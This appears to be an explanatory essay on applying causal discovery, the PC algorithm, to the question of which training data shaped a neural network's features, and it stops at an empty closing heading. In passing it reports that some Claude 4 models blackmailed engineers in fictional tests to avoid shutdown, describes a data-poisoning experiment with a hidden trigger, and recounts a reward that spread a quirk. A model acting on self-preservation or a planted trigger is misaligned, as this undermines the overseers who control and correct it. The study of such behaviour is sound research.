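# Using conditional-independence tests to find which training data shaped a neural network's features

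## What is being asked, and the ideas the answer needs

Training data attribution means estimating how a trained model would differ if some of its training data had been different. Most work starts from a model's output and looks for the training examples that influenced it, but one can also start from the model's internals. A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, which represent properties of the input, such as that a sentence is in French or that a bracket is still open. These properties are called features, and a network usually represents each one as a direction in its activations. Only some parts of the training data made a given feature appear or made it stronger.

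Causal discovery is a branch of statistics that tries to work out from data which variables cause which. Its constraint-based methods test which variables are independent of one another once others are known, then look for a causal graph that would produce that pattern. The PC algorithm is the standard method of this kind. From one set of trained models, it might identify all the effects of the training data on the networks' features, including which are direct and which pass through another feature. The question is whether it can do so reliably for deep networks.

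### A running example

A researcher trains the same language model many times, varying the amounts of code (D1) and legal text (D2) from run to run. D1 and D2 are data groups, meaning sets of training examples that she includes, leaves out or varies in amount as one unit. After each run, she measures the strength of two features. F1 tracks whether the current word is inside an open bracket, and F2 tracks whether a word is a term defined earlier in the same document. She records the amounts of D1 and D2 and the strengths of F1 and F2 in a table with one row per run.

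Intuition can't settle which data caused which feature, because different kinds of data share the same patterns. Code and contracts both contain many brackets, and both define terms before using them. Programs do this with variables, and contracts do it with names such as "the Supplier". Code may also affect F2 only indirectly, by strengthening F1, which the network then uses to build F2. Someone who wants to weaken F2 needs to know whether this is so, because removing code would then work only if nothing else in the data supplied F1.

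### What an answer is good for

The simplest use is tracing an unwanted trait to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. From GPT-5.1 on, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Answers written under an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Staff then found that the reward used to train this personality favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. The account gives no result from a model retrained without that reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the habit is an association and a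 plausible mechanism.

Researchers at Anthropic went further and changed the training data. Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think the original behaviour came from gaps in safety training, which left the model to rely on expectations it had most likely picked up from science fiction. The experiment shows that adding these documents and stories can lower the rate, but nobody retrained a model without the science fiction to test whether it had raised the rate.

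People who audit a dataset or plan to add one want to predict its effects before training rather than diagnose them afterward. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a public collection of assistant conversations. Its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its score for harmful answers rose from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They then ranked the conversations by estimated contribution to the harmful trait and trained on only the 5% ranked lowest. The instruction score was again 67, but the harm score was 0.8.

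### Influence on a feature, and mere resemblance

Tracing a single output back to training data tends to pick out examples that merely share words with that output. Kowal and colleagues describe a case where a user asks how to take revenge, and the model's violent answer also touches on identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions, which use a model's gradients to estimate the effect of reweighting a training example, picked out data about legal terms, tax relief and dining. When the researchers applied the same kind of calculation to the model's internal direction for "evil", it picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. A feature such as this direction is the better target when the concern is a trait, since the trait may appear in thousands of different answers.

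*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces parts of the network itself back to training data. It stud ​ies induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Blocking the training signal from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened these heads, while blocking it from an equal number of random examples made almost no difference. We use "caused" here in the sense this comparison tests, that changing the data changes the resulting model.

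Resemblance between a training example and a feature does not show that the example influenced the feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ranks training examples by how similarly the model represents them to its own output, and explicitly says this is "similarity not causation". Claiming influence would require estimating what retraining would have produced.

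In practice, the training passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence a model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of finding the passages behind a model's factual answers. A simple search by shared words was best at finding passages that state the fact. The paper's own gradient-based method was best at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model took one more training step on them. This extra step at the end of training was a stand-in for influence during training, which was impractical to measure by retraining. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer narrowed as models grew.

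Training data can even influence a trait that it doesn't visibly resemble. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love some animal and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They filtered out everything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of these examples. In one set-up, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt the student had seen in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. So a finding that some data caused a trait applies to a particular way of training and measuring, and may not hold for others.

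Resemblance can still be useful. Kowal and colleagues got their 5% result by ranking examples with a resemblance score, which compares each example's activations with the direction for the trait. But on a dataset of faulty maths solutions, which look nothing like the trait they induced, the same score sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The columns for F1 and F2 need numbers, and researchers commonly get them with one of two tools. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations. A researcher collects texts with and without a chosen property, runs them through the network, and finds the direction *v* that best separates the two sets of activations. The feature's activation on a new text *x* is the dot product of *v* and the text's activations *a(x)*. Because the researcher has to choose the property first,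 a probe can only find features that she thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations using a few active units out of many. Researchers treat each unit as a candidate feature and then have to work out what it stands for. Whether they use a probe or a sparse autoencoder, they need a number for how well the model represents the feature, called the feature strength. They must measure it the same way in every training run. For F1, it could be the accuracy of a bracket probe on a fixed set of test texts.

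### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define a causal effect through intervention. X has a causal effect on Y if, for some pair of values, forcing X to take one gives a different distribution of Y than forcing it to take the other. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B among the variables considered, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

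Three small graphs cover most of the ideas needed here. In a chain, D1 → F1 → F2, code in the training data (D1) strengthens bracket-tracking (F1), which strengthens the tracking of defined terms (F2). Across all runs, D1 and F2 are associated. Among runs with the same value of F1, knowing the amount of code doesn't help predict F2.

In a common-cause structure, F1 ← D1 → F2, code in the training data (D1) strengthens both features separately. The features rise and fall together from run to run, though neither affects the other. This association disappears if we hold the amount of code fixed.

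A collider, D1 → F2 ← D2, behaves the opposite way, because conditioning on it creates a dependence between two variables that have no causal connection. If the researcher picks the two amounts independently, D1 and D2 are unrelated across all runs. But among the runs in which F2 came out strong, a run with little code probably had a lot of legal text, since something must have strengthened F2.

The formal notion behind "no further information" is conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all values x and y and every z that can occur. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, set out the rule for reading such statements off a graph of any size. Take any path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of variables Z blocks the path if either of these holds:

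- Z contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there;
- the path has a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them. Geiger and colleagues cite a proof that no rule based on the graph alone can do better. X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph if Z d-separates them, and dependent given Z in at least one such distribution if it does not.

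Suppose the true graph of the running example has the arrows D1 → F1, F1 → F2 and D2 → F2. The only path from D1 to D2 runs through F2, a collider, so the two are independent unless we condition on F2 or one of its descendants. The case of descendants is easy to overlook. Suppose F2 improves the model's score on a test of legal reading. A researcher who discards all runs with a poor score has conditioned on a descendant of F2, so code (D1) and legal text (D2) will appear related in the runs she kept.

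What licenses the step from graph to data is the Markov condition: every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. For the graph just described, the joint distribution then splits into one factor for each variable:

P(D1, D2, F1, F2) = P(D1) · P(D2) · P(F1 | D1) · P(F2 | F1, D2)

The condition holds if no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. It would fail if an unrecorded change in the training set-up strengthened both features in some runs.

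Causal discovery infers the graph from the data, so it needs the converse assumption, faithfulness, which is that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a coincidence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show how such a coincidence can arise. Suppose one extra unit of code (D1) raises F1 by 0.5, one unit of F1 raises F2 by 0.6, and code also lowers F2 directly by 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which exactly cancels the direct effect, so D1 and F2 look unrelated even though D1 affects F2 by both routes. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, point out that distributions with such exact coincidences make up a vanishingly small part (a set of measure zero) of all those a graph allows. With a finite number of training runs, however, we cannot distinguish an exact cancellation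 from a near one.

### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

Even with faithfulness and unlimited data, the graph may remain undecided. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs over three variables. In the terms of the running example they are these:

| Graph | D1 and F2, nothing else known | D1 and F2, given F1 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 → F1 → F2 | dependent | independent |
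| D1 ← F1 ← F2 | dependent | independent |
| D1 ← F1 → F2 | dependent | independent |
| D1 → F1 ← F2 | independent | dependent |

The top three imply exactly the same independences. By Bayes' rule, P(D1) · P(F1 | D1) and P(F1) · P(D1 | F1) are the same joint distribution, so reversing an arrow can leave the independences unchanged. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same colliders among those whose two causes are not directly linked.

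Outside knowledge can help us choose between graphs that imply the same independences. The researcher fixed the amount of code, D1, before training began, so the features cannot have affected it. Of the top three rows, this leaves only D1 → F1 → F2. Time order doesn't tell us which way the arrow runs between two features of the same trained model. If code acts on both F1 and F2, and the features are also linked to each other, then D1, F1 and F2 form a triangle that implies no independences, and F1 → F2 fits as well as F2 → F1.

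The second data group lets us tell from the table of runs whether F1 acts on F2 or F2 acts on F1. Suppose legal text (D2) acts directly on F2 only. If F1 acts on F2, then D2 and F1 are independent across runs, because F2 is a collider between them. If F2 acts on F1, then legal text affects F1 through F2, so D2 and F1 are dependent unless we condition on both F2 and D1.

### Partial correlation

To use any of this, a researcher needs a test for conditional independence, and the traditional choice is partial correlation. Fit a straight-line prediction of X from Z and another of Y from Z, and keep what each prediction missed. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is the correlation between those two sets of errors. For a single variable Z it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

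$$\rho_{XY|Z} = \frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Kalisch and Bühlmann apply the same formula repeatedly to deal with larger sets.

Suppose D1 correlates with F1 at 0.8, F1 with F2 at 0.5, and D1 with F2 at 0.4. The numerator of the partial correlation between D1 and F2 given F1 is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, as expected for a chain. For the collider, suppose D1 and D2 are uncorrelated and each correlates with F2 at 0.6. Their partial correlation given F2 is −0.36 / 0.64, or about −0.56.

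*Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) treats a non-zero partial correlation given all other variables as showing that none of them can explain the correlation away. This is too strong as a guide to causes, since D1 and D2 have a sizeable partial correlation but no causal link. Kalisch and Bühlmann therefore distinguish two kinds of graph. The first links two variables whenever they are dependent given all the others. The second, the skeleton of a causal graph, links them only if they stay dependent given every possible subset of the others, including the empty one. To check this stricter requirement, which D1 and D2 fail, the PC algorithm has to test many subsets.

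Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a multivariate normal distribution. When Z is fixed, X and Y are still jointly normal, and their correlation equals the partial correlation; *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (2019) takes this fact as its starting point. Since two jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent, a partial correlation of zero means that X and Y are independent given Z.

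Apart from a few special cases, this equivalence holds only for the normal distribution. It fails even for the normal's closest relatives, the elliptical distributions, which include heavier-tailed versions of the bell curve. *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) points out that conditional independence never holds in any elliptical distribution except the normal, so a partial correlation of zero cannot be a sign of it. Partial correlation can also mislead in the other direction. *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (2026) gives an example in which two variables are independent given a third, but their partial correlation is arbitrarily close to 1. Something similar could happen with F1 and F2. Suppose both features are strongest at a middling amount of code and weak at either extreme, with D1 their only common cause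 and no arrow between them. The best straight line through this hump is flat, so subtracting it removes nothing, and the two features still look tightly linked after "controlling" for code.

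## Choosing the variables, the samples and the effect to be measured

A correlation is computed across the rows of a table, so its meaning depends on what each row represents. In the running example, each row is a training run, which is expensive. A researcher with only one trained model can still fill thousands of rows by using one for each input she shows the model, or one for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). The tables look similar, but she can directly test which training data shaped the features only if the rows are training runs.

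### What one row stands for

Suppose a researcher shows one finished model 100,000 passages and records how active features F1 and F2 are on each. Independence tests on these records may suggest that the model computes one feature from the other, but they can't link either feature to D1, the amount of code in the training data. She trained the model once, on one amount of code, so D1 has the same value in every row, however many passages she adds. A constant is independent of everything, whatever else we condition on.

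Replacing D1 with a label for whether each passage is code doesn't help either. That would show that F1 responds to code, but the model might have learned to track brackets from contracts and then applied this to code. Researchers have learned causal graphs over features from tables of inputs, but those graphs describe how one model computes, not which data shaped it.

With checkpoints the data do vary, since the model has read more code by step 20,000 than by step 10,000. The trouble is that the rows are not separate draws. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the standard training step as

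$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{n \in \text{batch } t} \nabla \ell_n(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, η the step size, B the number of examples in a batch and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss on one example. Each model is the previous one plus a small correction, so neighbouring rows are nearly copies. If two series each have a correlation of φ between successive checkpoints, and neither drifts, then *n* checkpoints provide roughly as much information about the correlation between the two series as *n*(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) independent rows. At φ = 0.95, a thousand checkpoints are equivalent to about 51 independent rows.

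In practice the series do drift. Many features get stronger during training, and the total amount of code read can only rise. Any two quantities that rise throughout a run will correlate, so code would appear to predict features it didn't affect. She could randomise which batches contain code and look at how F1 changes just after them, but this measures the short-term effect at that stage of training, not the effect on the finished model.

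Checkpoints are still the right tool for finding when a feature appears. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that models are best seen as snapshots of an evolving process, and cite earlier work in which induction heads formed abruptly early in training.

In a table with one row for each separately trained model, the training data varies between rows and the rows are independent. The sample size, *n*, is the number of training runs. Testing each model on a million passages instead of a thousand makes the entries more precise but does not increase *n*.

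In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models of about 374 million parameters on different mixtures of text and code, with five random seeds for each mixture (a seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights). They estimate that repeating the pretraining would take about 750 days on one of Google's AI chips. With training this compute-intensive, dozens of runs are realistic, but thousands would require much smaller models.

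### What randomising the data buys

Comparisons between existing models, some trained with code and some without, take less compute than training new models but give weak evidence, as Petty and colleagues explain. Developers often don't disclose their data or settings. Code Llama is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so comparing the two mixes the effect of code with that of more training. In one earlier experiment, the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens (pieces of words) and the model without it on about 26.5 billion, and the two also differed in architecture and optimiser settings. In a causal graph, the developer's choices are a hidden common cause of the data and the features.

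A researcher who draws the amounts of code and legal text at random removes this common cause. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) sets out the reasoning for a drug trial, and it carries over directly. It needs three conditions:

- The outcome does not affect the treatment. This holds because the data come first.
- Treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause. A random draw shares no causes with anything that happens in training.
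- Nobody has selected the samples by their results.

If these hold, any dependence between D1 and F1 means that code affects F1, and

$$P(F_1 \mid do(D_1 = d)) = P(F_1 \mid D_1 = d)$$

where *do* means setting the amount of code by intervention. She can therefore estimate the effect by comparing average F1 in runs with much code and runs with little. The framework also lets her tell a search algorithm that no arrow runs from a feature to a data group, an assumption that *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data* (2019) calls exogeneity.

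The selection condition is the easiest to break by accident. Discarding runs with a poor score breaks it, as in the earlier example of the legal reading test. Dropping failed runs also breaks it if too much code in the data makes training unstable. She should keep the failed runs, or at least report how failures depend on the data.

Randomising the training data does not randomise the features, so F1 and F2 can still have a hidden common cause. For example, an unrecorded change in the learning rate or a favourable set of initial weights could strengthen both. Establishing a causal arrow between the two features is therefore as hard as in any observational study.

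The arrows can also run from features to data when a model helps produce its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. If a model that tracks brackets well writes more code and then trains on that code, F1 affects D1. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes the effect of downweighting an early example with all later data held fixed from the effect when the altered model collects new data. It gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. To keep the benefits of randomisation, the researcher would have to define D1 as something she sets in advance, such as the share of coding prompts, and count the generated data among its effects.

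### Total and direct effects

Randomisation lets us interpret the dependence as a total effect. Suppose one more unit of code raises F1 by 0.5, one unit of F1 raises F2 by 0.6, and code also raises F2 directly by 0.1. Comparing runs with more and less code then gives a total effect on F2 of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 per unit of code. A researcher needs this number to predict how F2 will change if she removes code and lets everything else change in response.

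The direct effect, 0.1, is how much code would change F2 if F1 stayed the same. She needs it to judge whether removing code would still weaken F2 if other data kept F1 strong. But she can't set F1 by hand, so she has to compare runs in which it came out equal, and randomisation no longer prevents bias in that comparison. If the learning rate affects both features, F1 is a collider on the path D1 → F1 ← learning rate → F2, so holding F1 fixed links code to F2 even if there is no direct effect. The direct effect also depends on which variables she includes. If she measures another feature that lies between code and F2, some or all of the direct effect may become indirect.

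### Removing, adding, replacing or reweighting

"The effect of code" is still ambiguous, because the code could either replace text or be added to it. Petty and colleagues tested both. In their "competitive" setting, every model read 132 billion tokens, of which 0% to 90% were code, so more code meant less text. In their "additive" setting, every model read 132 billion tokens of text, plus code that made up as much as half of the total. More code meant longer training, so they also trained text-only models of the same total length for comparison. The additive setting is needed because a skill could decline in the competitive one just because the model read less text.

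The choice also affects what an independence test can do. If code and legal text are the only data and the total is fixed, the amount of legal text (D2) is always the total minus the amount of code (D1). Their correlation is −1, and no analysis can separate their effects. If ordinary web text makes up the rest of the total, she can draw D1 and D2 independently, but each effect is then the effect of replacing web text with code or legal text. Petty and colleagues also note that source code contains comments in English and that their text probably contained some code, so an arrow from "code" to a feature might be due to the comments.

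Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured how much such choices matter. They define influence by three things: the behaviour measured (B), the change made to a training example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. The influence of example *k* is the expected change in B:

$$I(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta_k^{\text{changed}}) - B(\theta^{\text{original}})\right]$$

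Researchers often blame disagreement between attribution methods on approximation error. To remove most of that error, Li and colleagues used a simple image classifier (logistic regression) with a single best solution. They ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one choice at a time, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

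| Choice altered | Rankings compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss on a test image; lead of the right class over its closest rival | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | loss on a test image; raw score of the right class | 0.41 |
| Change to the data | removing an example; giving it very slightly more weight | 0.98 |
| Change to the data | removing an example; giving it much more weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | one further training step; five steps | 0.96 |
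| Training process | one further training step; re-optimising after a tiny change in weight | 0.04 |

Two methods can both be accurate and still rank different examples as most influential. In a small neural network, removal and reweighting gave nearly unrelated rankings (correlations of −0.05 and 0.06), though some of the disagreement may be noise from re-optimising a network with many possible solutions. These experiments rank single examples by their influence on outputs. Nobody has shown that rankings of data groups by their influence on features would differ as much between methods.

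The choice of behaviour matters in language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had poisoned so that a trigger phrase in a certain context produced a wrong answer. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints. When they measured the behaviour as the score of the specific wrong answer, the ranking put the poisoned examples near the top (0.87 on a scale where chance is about 0.1 and perfect is 1), but the figure fell to 0.48 when they used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples ranked by the wrong answer's score and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed the poisoned examples themselves.

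### One seed or the average over seeds

Training twice on the same data with different seeds gives different models, so we also have to decide whether the question is about one model or about what training usually produces. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction accordingly. Let *f(w)* be the measured result of training on dataset *w*, and *g(w)* a prediction of it:

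$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g(w) - f(w))^2\right] = \left(g(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better method can shrink only the first term. The second is variation between seeds, which no fact about the data can explain.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness between training runs by fixing the seed and the order of the data, then asking how that one model would have turned out with different training data. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, they predicted the loss after dropping a random 1% of the fine-tuning data, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. This approach suits an investigation of a model already in use. Someone planning the next model needs the average effect across runs, which they can estimate by repeating the calculation with several seeds. Biderman and colleagues complain that papers often confuse effects on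 one run with average effects. They add that data seen late in training has more influence, so the answer for one run depends partly on the order of its data.

A fresh seed for each row is the natural choice for the table of runs. If the seed were fixed, and the datasets were fixed for each pair of amounts, F1 and F2 would be exact functions of D1 and D2. Neither feature would then vary once she conditioned on D1 and D2, so she could learn nothing about the link between the features.

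The variation between seeds can be large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs with identical settings in which the strength of a trained behaviour, measured on 20 test prompts, was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The training data judged responsible also changed with the seed. *f-INE* (2025) describes similar inconsistency in influence scores, and warns that deleting data that looked unimportant in one run may hurt the next run. With several runs at each mixture, a researcher can at least see how much of a feature's variation comes from the seed.

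Measuring only the average effect of training data can miss other changes. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the training example whose removal most changed the average prediction was different from the one whose removal most changed the whole distribution of predictions across runs. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the outcome much less certain. A data group can affect a feature in this way too, for instance by making some runs learn it and others not. A correlation might miss this effect even though the data group and the feature are dependent.

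Averaging also makes the scale of measurement matter. Li and colleagues prove that replacing a measure with any strictly increasing function of it preserves rankings, but this is only true for a single outcome. Suppose one data group always gives a feature strength of 0.5, and another gives 0.1 or 0.8 with equal probability. The first group has the higher average (0.5 against 0.45). If we square the strengths before averaging, the second group has the higher average (0.325 against 0.25). The researcher should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

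### Measuring the same feature in every run

All of this assumes that the F1 column holds the same quantity in every row. But networks trained from different seeds arrange their activations differently, so the direction that represents open brackets in one model generally has no meaning in another. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this, because their units are in no particular order and a unit found in one model often doesn't appear in another.

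Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Each unit has an encoder vector, which detects a feature, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. The researchers paired the units of two autoencoders one to one to maximize similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A unit counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For autoencoders with 131,000 units on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of units were shared. Many of the others had sensible interpretations, so a unit that looks meaningful may be missing from an autoencoder trained with a different seed.

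The figure depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder and on what counts as a match. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of units matched in an autoencoder with only 15 units. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which requires two units to be each other's nearest neighbours, reports 1.1% to 3.9%. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they found that autoencoders trained on different collections of text still shared 26% to 59% of their directions. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 units had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 units, and the common features were the most likely to persist. They studied models that produce embeddings (numerical summaries of texts), and it's unclear how far their results apply to models that generate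 text.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to study the features that go missing from one seed to another. About 52% of an autoencoder's units reappeared in nearly all the others, and about 10% in almost none. But the unstable units lay mostly within a smaller region of the activation space that was much the same across seeds. The autoencoders seem, at least in part, to represent the same region with different axes. If F1 is one of these unstable features, tracking the whole region would be more reliable than tracking a single unit.

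Training can also make units more repeatable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights, which raised the shared fraction of live units from under 2% to about 35%. Most units died in the process, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 live in one autoencoder.

These studies vary the autoencoder's seed, size or training data and keep the model fixed. In the table of runs, the model and its training data change too, so we can't assume that even the stable features will appear in every model. Cosine similarity also isn't a sensible way to match features here, because the coordinates of two separately trained networks have no common meaning. She could instead run both models on the same texts and pair units that are active in the same places. But some unit will always be the best match, even in a model that never learned the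 feature. If she sets a minimum similarity and drops the runs that fall below it, she is again selecting runs by their results.

For a feature that a researcher can name in advance, a probe is usually the better measure. She keeps the labelled texts, the layer and the fitting procedure the same, fits a new direction in each model, and records its accuracy on held-out texts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give indirect support for this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they increased an autoencoder's training data from 5 to 50 million tokens, the share of units that strictly matched those of a reference autoencoder rose from 2% to 29%, but the accuracy with which the best single unit picked out a named concept hardly changed. So a concept can be equally easy to detect even when the units that carry it differ.

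High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. If the probe is nearly perfect in every run, there is also almost no variation to explain. The probe may pick up surface cues, so the researcher should fit the same probe to an untrained network as a baseline. The test texts must not appear in any of the data groups, or F1 will partly measure whether the model has memorised them.

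A behavioural test, such as measuring how often the model closes its brackets correctly, avoids the problem of matching and shows that the model uses what it has learned. But a behaviour may depend on several features, so an arrow into it is hard to interpret as an arrow into F1. The test also needs many prompts, because with only 20 and a true rate of one half, the standard error is 0.11.

Noise of this kind does more than blur the results. Take the earlier chain in which D1 correlates with F1 at 0.8, F1 with F2 at 0.5, and D1 with F2 at 0.4, so that the partial correlation of D1 and F2 given F1 is zero. Suppose her measurement of F1 correlates with the true strength at 0.9. The first two correlations shrink to 0.72 and 0.45, and the partial correlation becomes

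$$\frac{0.4 - 0.72 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.72^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} \approx 0.12$$

With enough runs, a test will detect this and report a direct effect of code on F2 that doesn't exist. Before relying on such an effect, she could measure F1 twice in every run, on separate sets of texts, to see how noisy the measurement is.

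## Running the PC algorithm, and the conditions under which it is consistent

The PC algorithm turns the table of training runs into a causal graph in two stages. It first tests pairs of variables for independence to find which are directly linked, then adds arrowheads to the links by fixed rules. It is named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

### Finding the links

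An early algorithm called SGS found the skeleton by testing each pair of variables with every possible set of the others held fixed. Yu, Li and Liu (2016) explain in *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. Twenty variables form 190 pairs with 2¹⁸ possible sets each, so SGS could need nearly 50 million tests.

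PC needs far fewer because it only tries sets of neighbours. Suppose X and Y have no direct link and Y doesn't affect X. By the Markov condition, Y is then independent of X given Y's direct causes. Those causes are all linked to Y, so the algorithm can find a suitable set among the variables still linked to X or to Y. Kalisch and Bühlmann lay out the steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test every pair for independence with nothing held fixed, and delete the link if the test finds no dependence.
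3. Test each remaining pair again with one other variable held fixed, trying every variable still linked to either member of the pair. Delete the link as soon as one of these tests finds no dependence.
4. Do the same with sets of two neighbours, then three, and so on. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to make up a set.

Each time the algorithm deletes a link between two variables, it records the set of variables it was holding fixed. This is the pair's separating set, and the second stage depends on it.

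The number of tests can still grow exponentially with the number of neighbours, for instance if one data group affects dozens of features. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, present an algorithm whose test count depends instead on the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another by links that independence tests can't orient. This size is often much smaller than the number of neighbours, but they prove that every method based on conditional-independence tests needs a number of tests exponential in it.

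The PC algorithm's computing time is seldom the obstacle in our case, since training the models takes far longer. On a desktop computer of the mid-2000s, Kalisch and Bühlmann's program took about a second for 100 variables with two neighbours each on average, and about 25 minutes for 1,000 variables with eight.

### Testing one link

With a finite number of runs, a sample partial correlation *r* is practically never exactly zero, so the algorithm needs a rule for when it is close enough. The usual choice is Fisher's z test. For X and Y given a set Z of |Z| variables, measured in *n* training runs, we compute

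$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

and keep the link if

$$\sqrt{n-|Z|-3}\;|z| > \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The significance level α is the probability that the test rejects independence when the two variables are independent given Z. At α = 0.01 the right-hand side is 2.576. The transformation helps because the standard deviation of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − |Z| − 3) whatever the true correlation is. Holding one more variable fixed reduces precision as much as losing one run.

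*The Dual PC Algorithm and the Role of Gaussianity for Structure* (Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa, 2021) points out that Gaussian data also allow an exact test based on the t distribution. The two tests differ little at realistic sample sizes. With 100 runs, α = 0.01 and nothing held fixed, both need a correlation of about 0.256 to reject independence.

Fisher's test limits how often a single test finds a dependence that isn't there, but not how often it misses a real one. PC deletes a link whenever the evidence for dependence is too weak, so when the sample is too small to detect a real dependence, PC treats it as an independence and bases further conclusions on that error.

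### Adding the arrowheads

The second stage starts by identifying colliders. Suppose X and Y are both linked to M but not to each other. If M is not in the separating set of X and Y, the algorithm makes M a collider, X → M ← Y. In a chain or a common-cause structure, X and Y would have become independent only with M held fixed, so M would be in the set.

The algorithm then applies four rules, named after Christopher Meek, until none of them adds another arrowhead. A dash stands for a link without a direction.

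- If A → B – C, and A and C are not linked, then B → C.
- If A → B → C and A – C, then A → C.
- If A – B → D and A – C → D, B and C are not linked, and A – D, then A → D.
- If A – B → C → D, B and D are not linked, A and C are linked, and A – D, then A → D.

Each rule orients a link by ruling out the opposite direction, which would create either a cycle or a collider that the previous step should have found. Links that no rule can orient stay undirected, because the Markov equivalence class contains graphs with the arrow pointing either way.

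### Using the fact that data precede features

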